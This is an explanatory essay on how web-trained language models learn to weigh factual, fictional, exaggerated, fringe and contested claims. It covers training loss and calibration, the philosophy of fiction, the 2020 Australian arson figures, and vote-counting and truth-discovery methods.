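# How language models trained on web text sort and weigh true, false and contested claims

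## How a language model learns from web text without labels

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers produce one by running it over a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, and adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the text in those documents. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude began this way. The documents include encyclopedia articles, news reports, novels, sales copy, jokes, fringe theories (claims that some people sincerely believe but nearly everyone who studies the subject rejects) and unresolved disputes among informed people. Hardly any of these documents are labeled by type.

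*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) opens by observing that language models tend to prefer the correct answer to a question even when the documents they were trained on give contradictory answers. The training signal does not mark answers as true or false, so any explanation of this preference has to start from what the signal does reward.

### From web pages to tokens

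A web corpus is text that developers have extracted from web pages for training. Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive that keeps adding snapshots of the web. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with all their training data, so the steps from archive to model are unusually well documented. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report starting with 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. They filtered out spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies eliminated two thirds of those, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

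A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model predicts. Common words usually stay whole, and other strings are split into fragments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D/EEP/SEE/K. The Olmo 3 training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion for another recent model. Common Crawl pages supply 76.1% of the Olmo mix and academic PDFs 13.6%, and most of the rest is code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%, about one token in 2,400. The mix of web pages varies between corpora. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that in a collection drawn from the Portuguese web archive, 41% of tokens came from media sites and 43.7% from blogs.

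How often a claim occurs in training also differs from how often it occurs on the web. Removing duplicates reduces a press release that a thousand sites copied word for word to one document, but if a thousand people each put a rumour in their own words, all thousand documents remain. The Olmo team then deliberately repeated some documents, partly by setting the proportions of the mix and partly by adding extra copies of web pages that a quality classifier scored highly. The team's mathematical web pages held 34.1 billion tokens before mixing and 152 billion after, so each went through training four or five times on average. The classifier had learned "quality" from chatbot-style exchanges and from ELI5, a forum where people explain things in simple terms, so a clear explanation of something false could presumably score well.

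### What the loss rewards

Training goes through the corpus in chunks, sequences of tokens that the model processes independently. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability that the token actually in the text received. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number. Summed over a text of *T* tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss:

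$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with its current internal numbers $\theta$. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a great deal if that probability was near 0. The program keeps adjusting $\theta$ in small steps that lower the loss.

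Take a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, and suppose that 100 documents contain it. In 70 of them the next thing is answer A, that the glass breaks. In the other 30 it is answer B, seven years of bad luck. Treat each answer as a single token, and let the model have nothing but the question to go on. If it gives A the probability *q*, its average cost per document is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

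in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Prediction (A / B) | Cost where A follows | Cost where B follows | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.357 | 1.204 | **0.611** |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The more confident prediction of 0.9/0.1 lowers the loss slightly on 70 documents and raises it a lot on 30. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives *q* = 0.7. The loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the training text after the same context, which is called frequency matching. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form, in which the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the data's distribution and the model's that is zero only when the two agree.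 In the mirror example the constant is 0.611, the lowest loss any prediction can reach, and the 0.9/0.1 model's loss is 0.154 higher.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. If 70 documents had repeated the superstition, the loss would be lowest when the model gave it a probability of 0.7, and a model that gave it less would score worse on the only measure used in training. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood on the training text. Other mistakes come from fitting the text badly, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123. A better fit should reduce arithmetic mistakes but increase imitative falsehoods. Results on the paper's 817 questions, which were written to draw out misconceptions, gave some support to this. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror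 question with "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered with the seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human.

The comparison of models by size is somewhat suspect because 437 of the questions came from a set filtered to remove those the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This biases the test against that model, but it does less to explain why the largest model in a separate family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, and the result is evidence about imitation of web text, not about the assistants people use now.

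Real models never reach the minimum loss exactly, but there are reasons to think they come close to being calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Training should correct this, because simply lowering the model's confidence on that set would reduce the loss. They tested this idea in over 650 evaluations, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping answers with the same meaning. Nearly all models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when asked for short answers. When 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with under a billion parameters.

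Calibration is a weaker property than frequency matching, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a uniform distribution over all texts passes their minimal version of the calibration test with no knowledge of the language. A match at the next token also may not extend to whole passages, because a model accumulates error when it continues from its own output, as *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains.

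### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and largest stage. The resulting model is called a base model. For Olmo 3, base-model training used over 90% of the computation. It ended with two shorter rounds of the same kind of training, one on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering, and one on long documents.

Post-training, which has three steps in Olmo 3, then shapes how the model answers. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction with the same loss, but on example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of a better and a worse answer and raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and is rewarded for those that pass a check or that a judge rates highly. From preference tuning on, the model no longer does best by matching how often each continuation appears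 in the text. If raters always prefer the answer in which the glass breaks, the model can raise that answer's probability from 0.7 to nearly 1 without a penalty.

Researchers have measured the change. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and found that the base and fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated and the preference-tuned version clearly was not. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions tracks its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matches it less closely afterward. They also cite studies in which post-training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which is presumably a large part of why current assistants don't say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. But the results depend on how good the rewards are. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and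 colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argue that a system will probably produce some falsehoods wherever people fail to penalize them, and judging whether a statement is true takes more time than judging whether it is appealing.

### The same question after different openings

In the mirror example, the model's only input was the question. In a real document, text comes before the question, and the formula conditions on all of it that falls within the chunk. Suppose that 60 of the 100 documents are reference articles, of which 54 continue with the breaking glass, and the other 40 are novels, of which 24 continue with the bad luck. The total is still 70 to 30. A model whose predictions respond to the difference can give 0.9/0.1 after an encyclopedia heading and 0.4/0.6 after the opening of a novel. The 0.9/0.1 prediction, which was too confident for the 100 documents as a whole, exactly matches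 the proportions in the reference articles. The model's average loss is 0.464 nats, compared with 0.611 for the best prediction that ignores the opening.

A model that is working correctly can assign the highest probability to different answers to the same question, depending on whether it is continuing an encyclopedia or a novel, with no change to its parameters. Nobody has to label encyclopedias as more reliable than novels. The two kinds of text continue differently, so a model that distinguishes them has a lower loss. Training favours distinguishing British from American spelling for the same reason, although spelling has no bearing on truth.

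Lin and colleagues found that putting a "helpful" or a "harmful" prompt before their questions changed how often the largest GPT-3 answered truthfully. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored each claim twice, once after a lead-in announcing a factual statement and once after a lead-in announcing a non-factual one, and took the difference as evidence for the claim. In English, a true claim scored higher than a false one about 78% of the time, compared with 58% in Hindi and 50% by chance. The framing clearly shifts the probabilities in a way that is related to truth, though only barely in some languages.

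A language model can give false answers when the context doesn't show what kind of document it is continuing. A question on its own could appear in many kinds of document, and the model's prediction blends what would follow in each. When asked which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. When researchers in Oxford asked it for the closest supermarket, it placed one on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. Evans and colleagues describe this answer as true in a common context of the training text but false in the actual one.

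Unlike the contexts in the 100-document example, long contexts almost never repeat word for word, so most of them have no frequency for the model to match. The model instead has to apply what it learned from similar contexts, and its predictions depend on which contexts it treats as similar.

### Which traces of kind survive

A person who opens a web page sees the address, the site's name, the menu and perhaps a banner reading "Satire" before reading the text. Most of this never reaches the model. The Olmo 3 pipeline uses the web address to block unwanted sites, then drops it from the extracted text, though some developers put the address back in front of each document as a source tag. *CuraWeb* (2026) strips headers, footers and advertisements, and the pipeline of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* adds a filter for leftover navigation bars and template text. This kind of extraction removes a lot of text.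 *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) obtained about 100 billion tokens per snapshot by keeping all the text in each page, and 45 billion with a standard tool that keeps the main text.

Removing clutter from web pages improves the models, but the same tools can also remove information that helps show whether a claim is reliable. According to *CORTEX* (2026), the extraction program Resiliparse, which both Olmo 3 and *CuraWeb* use, does not reliably recover a page's publication date, so the text may not show that a claim from 2014 is older than its correction. Deduplication may also remove useful context. Olmo 3's deduplication removes passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, keeping at least one copy, so a long disclaimer at the foot of every page of a satire site could disappear from many of those pages. How much of the layout survives depends on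 the software. With identical filtering afterwards, *AICC* (2025) got 372 billion tokens from one parser and 317 billion from another.

Chunking can separate a clue from the text it belongs to. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) shows a Wikipedia article on the American football player Josh Allen split into two chunks, the second of which calls him only "Allen". A novel is much longer, so the model predicts most of it without the title page and the words "Chapter One", which are in the first chunk.

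Without labels, a model has to rely on clues in the text itself, such as vocabulary, tense, the density of dates and names, phrases like "according to" or "she whispered", and the surrounding sentences. These clues indicate genre more reliably than truth. To study how models memorize, *FictionalQA* (2025) presented the same invented facts as news articles, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and blog posts. An invented event described in the style of an encyclopedia has the same surface features as a real one. A fringe theorist who writes like a physicist unintentionally creates the same problem. Training favors any grouping of text that improves prediction, and the model has to build its groups from these clues.

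## What separates fact, fiction, exaggeration, fringe theory and contested claim

Fact, fiction, exaggeration, fringe theory and contested claim don't fit on a single line from true to false, because they also differ in how claims are presented and whether informed people agree about them. A novelist can describe events that really happened, and a contested claim is usually either true or false, though informed people disagree about which. If a model kept only a probability of truth for each claim, it might rate "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" and "NASA staged the Moon landings" as about equally improbable. Those ratings would leave out the fact that people sincerely present the second as history, while Arthur Conan Doyle presented the first as fiction.

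We can separate these kinds better by asking whether the author asserts the claim (puts it forward as true), whether it is true, and how much informed support it has (how many of the people who have studied the matter accept it).

| Kind | Does the author assert it? | Is it true? | Informed support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Yes | Yes | Nearly everyone | Water contains hydrogen |
| Fiction | No | Usually not, but it can be | Doesn't apply | Holmes sat by the fire in Baker Street |
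| Exaggeration | Yes | No, but a weaker claim is | Only for the weaker claim | Police in one Australian state arrested 183 arsonists |
| Fringe theory | Yes | Almost always not | Almost nobody | NASA staged the Moon landings |
| Contested claim | Yes | Unsettled | Substantial on more than one side | Minimum wages cost many jobs |

The row for facts describes settled facts. There are also truths that nobody has discovered, and some that most experts currently reject.

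### Assertion and pretence

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, explained what assertion involves by comparing the openings of a news report and a novel. Eileen Shanahan reported in the *New York Times* that officials had rejected a proposal of President Nixon's. Iris Murdoch's novel opens with Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White pottering about a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary senses, but Shanahan takes on four obligations. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes, she must be able to give evidence for it, it must not already be obvious to her and her readers, and she commits herself to believing it. Murdoch takes on none of these. She pretends to make assertions without trying to fool anyone, as someone playing charades might pretend to be Nixon.

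Searle tests what an author has committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Shanahan would have been wrong if Nixon had never existed, but Murdoch made no mistake if Chase-White never existed. Conan Doyle, however, would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, because the stories refer to the real London.

Defining fiction as pretence is too broad, because people also pretend to assert things when they mimic someone or speak ironically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) notes. Many philosophers now focus on readers. On Gregory Currie's account, a writer of fiction intends readers to make believe the content because they recognize that the writer wants them to. Stacie Friend treats fiction and nonfiction as broad genres instead of looking for necessary and sufficient conditions.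 She places a work by weighing its features, such as how much of it the author invented, and gives the author's intentions a lot of weight. These accounts differ on mixed cases like the histories of Tacitus, which contain made-up battle scenes. Myths also don't fit the division between fact and fiction, though they are often a society's most important stories, according to *Fictional vs. Factual Narration*.

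None of these accounts defines fiction as falsehood, which would make a physics textbook with a mistake in it fiction. It's also unclear whether invention is enough to make something fiction. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", an article by Janet Cooke, who had made up much of it. Because she presented it as reporting, it was a false assertion by Searle's test. But the philosopher Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction by the author's inventiveness, counts it as fiction masquerading as fact. For a model learning about the world, Searle's test is more useful here, because readers were supposed to believe the article.

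### Misconceptions, lies, satire and hallucinations

Four other familiar words cut across the table.

A misconception is a false claim that many people believe, such as the idea that astronauts float because they are too far away for the Earth's gravity to matter. Popular support can differ greatly from support among informed people, so a fringe theory that becomes popular with the public is also a misconception.

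Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* (Marsili, 2024) compares two definitions of lying. In both, a liar states something they believe is false. One also requires an intent to deceive, and the other requires that the liar genuinely assert the statement. Neither requires the statement to be false, so a liar with bad information can accidentally tell the truth. Both are meant to exclude novels, jokes, irony and hyperbole. "I've told you a million times" isn't an exaggeration in the sense used in the table, because nobody is supposed to believe the number.

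Satire resembles fiction in that the writer doesn't assert the literal sentences, but it usually makes a serious point about real people. Searle allowed that an author can use pretended assertions to convey a real one that appears nowhere in the text.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model generates. The word describes where a statement came from. If someone then posts it on a website as true, it becomes an ordinary false assertion, and developers may collect it to train the next model.

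### Three hard cases

The sentence "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" seems to be both true and false. *Telling the Tale* (2020) gives two examples. Someone taking a general knowledge test should answer "true", but a naive tourist near the Underground station who asks whether the sentence is true should be told that it isn't, because Holmes is a fictional character. The philosopher David Lewis treated the quiz sentence as short for one that begins "In the Holmes stories". The longer sentence is a true assertion about some books, and anyone can check it by reading them. The tourist, however, is asking about London. When Conan Doyle wrote the stories, he wasn't making a claim about the books or about London.

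Some things are also true in a story without being stated in it. Readers assume that Holmes has a liver without Conan Doyle needing to mention it. Lewis's first analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is roughly that a claim is true in a story if it holds in the worlds most like ours in which someone tells the story as known fact. This explains why Holmes has a liver, but it causes a problem in "The Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope to kill its victim. If the real species can't climb ropes, the analysis implies that Holmes got the case wrong, when in the story he clearly got it right. Lewis's second analysis therefore replaces the real world with whatever the author's community openly believed. But it implies that God exists in any Victorian novel that takes no position on the matter. On either analysis, readers need information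 from beyond the text to know what is true in the story.

Novels can also contain true sentences. Searle took the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy that is part of the novel but not part of the story. In *War and Peace*, Pierre and Natasha are invented, but Napoleon and the war against him are real. Currie imagined a historical novelist whose inventions happen to match what occurred. Her book is still fiction, even though all of it is true. These examples suggest that we should classify claims rather than documents. A developer who removed every novel from a corpus would lose a lot of accurate history, but a model that treated every sentence in those novels as an assertion would treat Pierre and Natasha as real people.

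The same words can be satire, an honest mistake or a lie, depending on who posts them and why. If a satirical site runs a story about a town council banning rain on weekends, the writer isn't claiming that it happened. A reader who believes the story and copies it to a forum is making an honest mistake, while someone who knows it's false and copies it to another forum to make the council look foolish is lying. A person could compare the sites, but a model's training data may contain only the three near-identical passages. Deduplication may have reduced them to one, which isn't necessarily the original.

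### Fringe theories and the case of continental drift

Philosophers of science have tried to identify something in a theory itself that marks it as unscientific. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, so that a test could show it to be false. Larry Laudan objected that many crank theories meet this criterion. The claim that the Earth is flat, for example, has definite consequences that anyone can check, and they are wrong.

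Defining fringe theories by their lack of informed support avoids this objection but raises others. Someone has to decide who counts as informed, and this can be hard. For example, homeopaths have spent more time studying homeopathy than most chemists have. There is also no sharp boundary between the handful of experts who back a fringe theory and the substantial minority that makes a claim contested. How much space a minority view deserves in an answer is a separate question of fair weight.

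The bigger limitation is that informed support for a claim can change over time. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. But the forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents, and most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea for decades. Evidence from the ocean floor changed their minds in the 1960s, and moving continents are now part of plate tectonics, which nearly all geologists accept.

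Continental drift was true the whole time that informed support for it grew from little to nearly universal. Calling a theory "fringe" therefore always requires a date. A 1935 textbook could accurately describe drift as a minority view, but it was wrong if it called drift false. A corpus that contains a 1935 textbook rejecting drift and its 1985 replacement has two confident statements that contradict each other, possibly both undated.

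People who promote fringe theories often cite Wegener, whose case shows that experts can be wrong together. Few rejected theories have come back as his did, which is partly why his case is famous, so it gives little reason to expect that the next one will.

### The 183 arsonists

Bushfires burned across much of Australia in the southern summer of 2019–20. On 6 January 2020 the New South Wales Police Force announced that it had taken legal action against 183 people, 40 of them juveniles, for 205 bushfire-related offences since 8 November. The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people* (2020) reproduces the announcement. The legal action ranged from cautions to criminal charges. Police had charged 24 people with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Another 53 faced action for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban, and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match. One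 man had allegedly cooked food in scrubland during a ban, according to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021).

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) quotes a Facebook post from that month: "183 arsonists were arrested in one province: New South Wales". The post gives more than seven times the actual number of alleged arsonists and counts cautions as arrests. It is an exaggeration rather than a pure invention because a weaker version of the claim is true. Osborne (2020) reported that version for ABC News in the United States on 7 January, in *24 Australians arrested for deliberately setting fires this season*, and matched both numbers to the right groups.

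Also on 7 January, the newspaper *The Australian* ran a headline about an "arson arrest toll" of 183, a separate figure it had reached by combining figures from five states. The Australian Press Council considered complaints about the article and found no breach of its standards. It accepted that readers may have thought police had arrested an unusually high number of arsonists that season. But it also accepted that states define arson differently, which makes their figures hard to combine, and that the newspaper had taken reasonable steps to be accurate. The newspaper had changed its online version to make clear that the count began at the start of 2019.

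AAP FactCheck rated another post false for its unsourced claim that "183 people get arrested for starting fires". It found that 24 people in New South Wales, 10 in South Australia, 12 in Western Australia and 109 in Queensland were facing action over deliberately lit fires, though the Queensland figure included people who lit fires recklessly. These figures add up to 155, but Victoria had not yet published data for the season.

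So 183 was a correct count of people facing legal action in one state, but a questionable count of arson arrests across five. Someone who saw both figures could easily think one confirmed the other, even though they counted different things over different periods. Exaggerations like this are hard to catch because the number, the state, the season and the police action are all real.

The post that AAP FactCheck examined used the figure to mock people who blamed the fires on climate change. What caused the fires is a separate question, and even a correct count of arrests wouldn't settle it, because the count doesn't show how much of the burned land was due to arson.

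### An early test on GPT-3

In *Reliability Check*, Khatun and Brown (2023) collected 1,268 statements in six categories and asked text-davinci-003, a post-trained model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, about each one using four wordings. One asked "Is this true?" Another asked whether the statement was true "in the real world". A third addressed the model as a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge, and the fourth began "I think" and asked whether the user was right. The model had to reply yes or no. About half of the statements had a known answer, and they counted a reply as an error if it conflicted with that answer.

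| Category | Statements with a known answer | Errors: "Is this true?" | Errors: "in the real world" | Error rate, all four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 162 | 12 | 9 | 4.8% |
| Stereotype | 79 | 9 | 7 | 7.3% |
| Fact | 164 | 7 | 16 | 8% |
| Fiction | 87 | 21 | 5 | 13% |
| Controversy | 57 | 17 | 16 | 24% |
| Misconception | 98 | 29 | 28 | 26% |

The phrase "in the real world" reduced errors on fiction from 21 to 5 but errors on misconceptions only from 29 to 28. The three questions would predict this difference. A question about whether hobbits live in Middle-earth could be about Tolkien's books or about the world, and the phrase makes clear which is meant. It doesn't help with a misconception, because people who hold one are already talking about the real world. For example, the model agreed under all four wordings with the misconception that astronauts seem weightless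 because they are so far from the Earth.

The error rates have several weaknesses. GPT-3 itself had supplied 592 of the statements. The 24% rate covers only the 57 of 389 controversies that had a known answer. Forcing the model to answer yes or no also sometimes produced strange results. For example, it replied "no" to the statement that the Earth is the only known planet to support life, but mostly agreed with it when it could write full sentences. AIhub's *Large language models validate misinformation, according to research* (2024) describes the rates as how often GPT-3 agreed with incorrect statements, but the rates also include true statements that it rejected.

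Khatun and Brown acknowledge that the categories were hard to separate. They mention legal scholars who counted parents telling their children about Santa Claus as a conspiracy theory. Their example of fiction is the claim that Bigfoot lives in the forests of North America, but some people sincerely believe it, so it is a fringe theory by the definitions used here.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Khatun and Brown did not test ChatGPT or GPT-4, and their rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current assistants. Kalai and colleagues noted that post-training can reduce such errors, and an assistant that answers in sentences can mark a claim as fiction by adding "in Tolkien's books". Brown predicted that the problems would persist, telling AIhub that most other models learn from the output of OpenAI's models and so repeat their mistakes. Newer models can still pick up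 falsehoods. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a 2026 model on the bushfire posts, some of its answers claimed that people had been arrested for arson.

### What a text shows on its own

Fiction is easy to recognize in practice, although Searle argued that no property of a text's grammar or meaning identifies it as fiction, because a novelist can write any sentence that a reporter can. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, sorted the words of recent books into 40 broad types, such as body parts and verbs of perception, and trained a classifier on how often each type occurred. It separated fiction from nonfiction with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are fiction with the share of fiction that is flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Fiction uses more words for seeing, touching and moving, and for eyes and hands. A second classifier,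 built on the language model BERT, scored 0.80 from a single sentence and 0.90 from five.

These findings are compatible with Searle's argument, which is about what makes a text fiction, not about the features fiction usually has. The difference matters when someone writes fiction in the style of nonfiction, or the reverse. Piper and Zhou had GPT-4 write 100 made-up stories full of historical dates, with social groups in place of individual characters and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on pages from recent books labeled all of them nonfiction. Another, trained with folk tales as its examples of fiction, identified nearly all of them as fiction, and Piper and Zhou conclude that such stories are still easy to detect with the right training data. That may be too optimistic, since whoever builds the classifier has to know in advance which kind of fiction to train it on. Training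 on folk tales would probably not help with "Jimmy's World", which Cooke wrote to read like reporting.

A model can therefore learn a good deal from style about whether an author is asserting something, but much less about how many informed people support the claim. It can get useful clues when a writer mentions critics or complains that the establishment ignores the evidence. But someone arguing one side of a contested claim can write exactly like someone explaining a settled fact, and a model can't tell from a single document how many experts agree. It also needs to know what the author believed to recognize a lie, and what the weaker, accurate claim is to recognize an exaggeration. For example, the sentence about 183 arsonists contains no sign that the right number was 24.

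During pretraining, a model can get that knowledge only from other documents. For the bushfires, these include the police announcement, accurate reports such as Osborne's, the disputed newspaper tally, and however many copies and paraphrases of the Facebook posts the developers collected. The correct version may not be the most common one among them.

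## When counting reports leads to the truth

On many subjects, though not all, the correct version of a claim is also the most common one. People who know what year a minor politician was born all write the same year, while people who get it wrong write several different ones, so the true year can be the most common answer even if most reports are wrong. Statisticians worked on this idea long before anyone trained a language model, and their results give fairly exact conditions for when it holds.

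### Galton's ox

*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) describes a competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Competitors paid a fee to guess how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, hoping to win a prize. Galton took the median, or middle guess, of 787 entries because a majority of competitors would have considered any other guess too high or too low. The median was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the ox's dressed weight of 1,198 pounds.

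*Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) corrects some errors in Galton's article. His handwritten draft put the median guess at 1,208 pounds and the error at 11, and he seems to have miscopied the weight of the ox, which was 1,197. The median was still within 1% of the ox's weight.

The usual explanation for the crowd's accuracy is that guesses fall equally often on both sides of the true weight, so the errors cancel. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) sets out this explanation, then questions how much there is to explain. The errors cancel only if the crowd has no shared bias. If every competitor had guessed 100 pounds too high, a million more such guesses wouldn't have helped. The competitors also weren't a random crowd. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, Perry-Coste (1907) replied to Galton that most people who entered such contests were probably butchers, farmers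 and others who judged the weight of cattle for a living.

The method of combining the guesses also matters. If one person had written 100,000 pounds, the average of the 787 guesses would have risen by about 125 pounds, while the median would hardly have changed. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds that the median does better overall than the average, although it has its own problems.

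### Condorcet's jury theorem

Most claims on web pages aren't numbers, and nobody can take the median of two candidates for the author of a book. For these claims we have to count votes. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how well this works when there are two possible answers. Suppose that each of *n* voters, with *n* odd, independently has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

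$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure.

Voters need to be right more than half the time only when a question has two possible answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 database paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, proves a version for questions with *n* possible wrong answers, all equally likely to be chosen. The most common answer is then the most likely to be true as long as each source is right more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the time, or about 9% when there are ten wrong answers.

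If 40 of 100 independent reports are right and the other 60 are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer gets 40 votes and each wrong answer gets 6. If all 60 instead share a single misconception, such as the one about why astronauts float, the right answer loses by 60 to 40. The reporters are equally accurate in both cases, so the different result comes from whether their errors agree.

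The argument that the true answer will be the most common one depends on three conditions. The reports have to answer the same question, which is easy to check for a birth date and much harder for an idea. Reporters have to be more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, and they have to reach their answers independently.

### What copying does to the count

The last of these conditions often fails on the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false stories that spread from source to source, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

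In the earlier example of eleven reports that are each right 60% of the time, if five are really one original and four copies, those five are right or wrong together. If the original is right, a majority needs just one more correct report from the other six, which is nearly certain (99.6%). If the original is wrong, all six others have to be right, which happens 4.7% of the time. The majority is therefore right 0.6 × 0.996 + 0.4 × 0.047, or 62%, of the time, compared with 75% for eleven independent reports. Leaving out the four copies and counting the remaining seven reports would give the right answer 71% of the time, so including the copies is worse than having fewer reports. If a sixth report were also part of this group, the original and its copies would always decide the majority, which would then be right 60% of the time, the same as a single report.

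### Weighing sources by accuracy

Counting also treats every source as equally reliable, so it can favor the less probable answer. Suppose that a source that is right 90% of the time answers "yes" to a question, and three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time answer "no". If the true answer is yes, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4³, or 0.0576. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.0216. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, yes is now 2.7 times as likely as no, which makes it 73% probable.

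Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a vote in which each source has a weight:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

These weights are called log-odds. The source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and the others weigh 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. Six of these weaker sources would be needed to outvote the stronger one. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its answer is no better than a coin flip. A source that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

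The result changes when there are more possible wrong answers. Dong and colleagues use the weight ln(*np*/(1 − *p*)), where *n* is again the number of possible wrong answers. With *n* = 1, this is the ordinary log-odds. With *n* = 10, the good source has a weight of 4.50 and each mediocre source has 2.71, so three mediocre sources that agree outweigh the good one by 8.12 to 4.50. Mediocre sources are often wrong, but independent ones rarely make the same mistake when ten are possible. Two possible wrong answers are enough for the three to outweigh the good source.

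### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In practice, we don't know how often each website is right. If we knew which answers were true, we could work out which sites to trust, and vice versa. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews algorithms that estimate both together, an approach known as truth discovery.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources state where five computer scientists work. Source A is always right. Sources D and E copied their answers from C and made some changes.

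| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **MIT** | **MSR** | **MSR** | **UCI** | **Google** |
| B | Berkeley | **MSR** | **MSR** | AT&T | **Google** |
| C | **MIT** | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |
| D | **MIT** | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |
| E | MS | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |

The correct answers are in bold. A simple vote gets only Stonebraker and Bernstein right, because C and its copiers outvote A and B on the other three.

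TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2008, was an early attempt to do better than this. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set out its steps. Every source starts with a trust score *T* of 0.8. If a source is wrong with probability 1 − *T*, then the probability that all the independent sources behind an answer are wrong is the product of these numbers. TruthFinder takes the negative logarithm of this product and squeezes the result into a confidence between 0 and 1:

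$$\sigma(v) = -\sum_{s} \ln(1-T_s), \qquad C(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\sigma(v)}}$$

The sum runs over the sources that give answer *v*, and γ is a damping factor meant to account for some sources not being independent. Each source's new trust score is the average confidence of its answers, and the two calculations repeat until the scores settle. The full method also lets similar answers support each other.

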